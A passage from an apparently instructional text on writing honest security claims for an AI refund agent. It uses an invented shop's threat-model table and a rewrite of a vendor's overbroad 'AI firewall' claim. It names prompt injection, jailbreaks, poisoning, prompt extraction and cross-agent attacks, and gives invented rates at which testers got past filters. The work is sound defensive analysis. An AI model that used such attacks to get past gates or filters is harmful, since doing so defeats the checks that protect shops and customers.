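The shop can now write its own statement. Suppose it normally handles about 200 refunds a day, averaging 60 euros each, for a total of about 12,000 euros, and sets a daily cap of 15,000 euros. The agent also exchanges messages with a courier company's agent about deliveries. The version numbers and test results below are invented.

The statement would begin with the threat model. The defence protects the refund account, the customers' records and the service. Attackers may hold real customer accounts, write any text that the agent reads, and know how the filter and the gate work. The shop trusts the gate and its server, the customer login, the order records and the payment company. The statement applies to gate version 3.2 and filter version 4.1, and it expires when either changes.

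| Attack class | Claim | Assumption | Evidence | Who covers the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection to obtain more than 100 euros, or a refund on another customer's order | Prevent | Only the gate holds the payment password | Gate passed all 60 rule tests; two programmers checked every path through its code | The login team deals with stolen customer passwords |
| Prompt injection to obtain false refunds of up to 100 euros | Contain: total refunds cannot exceed 15,000 euros a day | The gate counts every payment, including simultaneous ones | 300 simultaneous requests did not exceed the cap | Staff check a sample of refunds each morning |
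| Jailbreaks that produce harmful text | Detect some | Every reply passes through the filter, and staff read its alerts | Testers who knew the design got past the filter in 9 of 20 tasks | The model provider's training and filters |
| Training poisoning by the provider or its suppliers | Exclude the backdoor; contain its effect on refunds | The gate does not rely on the model | The gate tests above; no evidence about the model | The provider, which shares its audit results |
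| Model extraction | Exclude | The model is not the shop's asset | None needed | The provider; the shop limits messages per customer to protect its own account |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Contain | The prompt holds no passwords or customer details | Staff check the prompt before each release | Nobody; the shop accepts that customers may learn its voucher rule |
| Compromise of the gateway | Contain refunds; exclude theft of messages and stored keys | The gate runs on another server and checks logins itself | Testers with full control of the gateway could not break the refund limits | IT staff, through fixed package versions and outside logs |
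| Compromise of the gate's server or an administrator's account | Exclude | The server and its administrators are trustworthy | None | IT staff and the cloud company; the payment company applies its own limit |
| Cross-agent attack through the courier's agent | Contain refunds; exclude false delivery reports | The gate treats the courier's messages as untrusted | Forged and altered messages did not get past the refund limits | The courier secures its agent; staff investigate disputed deliveries |

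Several rows, such as the one on training poisoning, contain two claims because a single word for the whole attack class would mislead.

The cap also creates a risk. On an ordinary day, about 3,000 euros in false refunds would be enough to make the gate start refusing honest customers, so an attacker could use up the cap just to harm the shop. The statement should therefore add that the cap protects the refund account but not the continued operation of the service, and that staff pay delayed refunds by hand.

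The provider may replace the model while the shop's filter and gate stay the same. The gate's tests would remain valid because the gate applies the same rules to any model's requests, but the jailbreak test would not, because the new model might produce harmful text more or less readily. The statement should give the model's version in the jailbreak test's row so that readers know when the result is out of date.

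### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose the filter's vendor advertises, "Our AI firewall stops every threat in the OWASP Top 10, in real time." The rewritten claim uses the 2026 edition of the list and names the product's version. The test results are again invented.

| OWASP entry | Claim | Assumption | Evidence | Who covers the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Detect some, and block what it detects | All text passes through the filter, including retrieved pages and tool results | Blocked 94% of 2,000 known attacks and 0.8% of ordinary messages; testers who knew the design succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios | The customer, with an action gate |
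| Sensitive information disclosure | Detect card numbers and passwords in listed formats | The reply contains them as plain text | Caught 99% of 1,000 examples; not tested on translated or encoded text | The customer, by limiting what the agent can read |
| Hidden context exposure | Detect word-for-word copies of the system prompt | The customer gives the filter the current prompt | Caught all 200 exact copies but only 12 of 50 paraphrases | The customer, by keeping secrets out of the prompt |
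| Supply chain risks | Prevent installation of altered releases of the filter; exclude other software | The customer checks signatures, and the vendor's build system is sound | The installer rejected all ten altered test releases | The customer and its other suppliers |
| Excessive agency; unbounded consumption | Exclude | The customer sets permissions and usage limits | None | The customer |
| Data and model poisoning | Exclude | The customer has chosen a model it trusts; the vendor answers for the filter's own model | None for the customer's model | The model provider |
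| Misinformation; weaknesses in vectors and embeddings; improper output handling | Exclude | The customer's software checks facts, controls access to documents and handles replies safely | None | The customer and the suppliers of that software |

The original sentence claimed to cover ten entries, but the table supports partial claims on four. The vendor could shorten it to: "Version 4.1 blocks many known prompt injections and some leaks of passwords, card numbers and system prompts. Skilled attackers can get past it, so use it with limits on what your agent can do."

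This version would probably sell fewer filters than the original, at least while competitors keep promising to stop everything. Buyers can reduce that disadvantage by asking every vendor to fill in the same five columns. They can then easily compare a vendor that leaves the evidence column empty with one that reports 17 failures out of 20.
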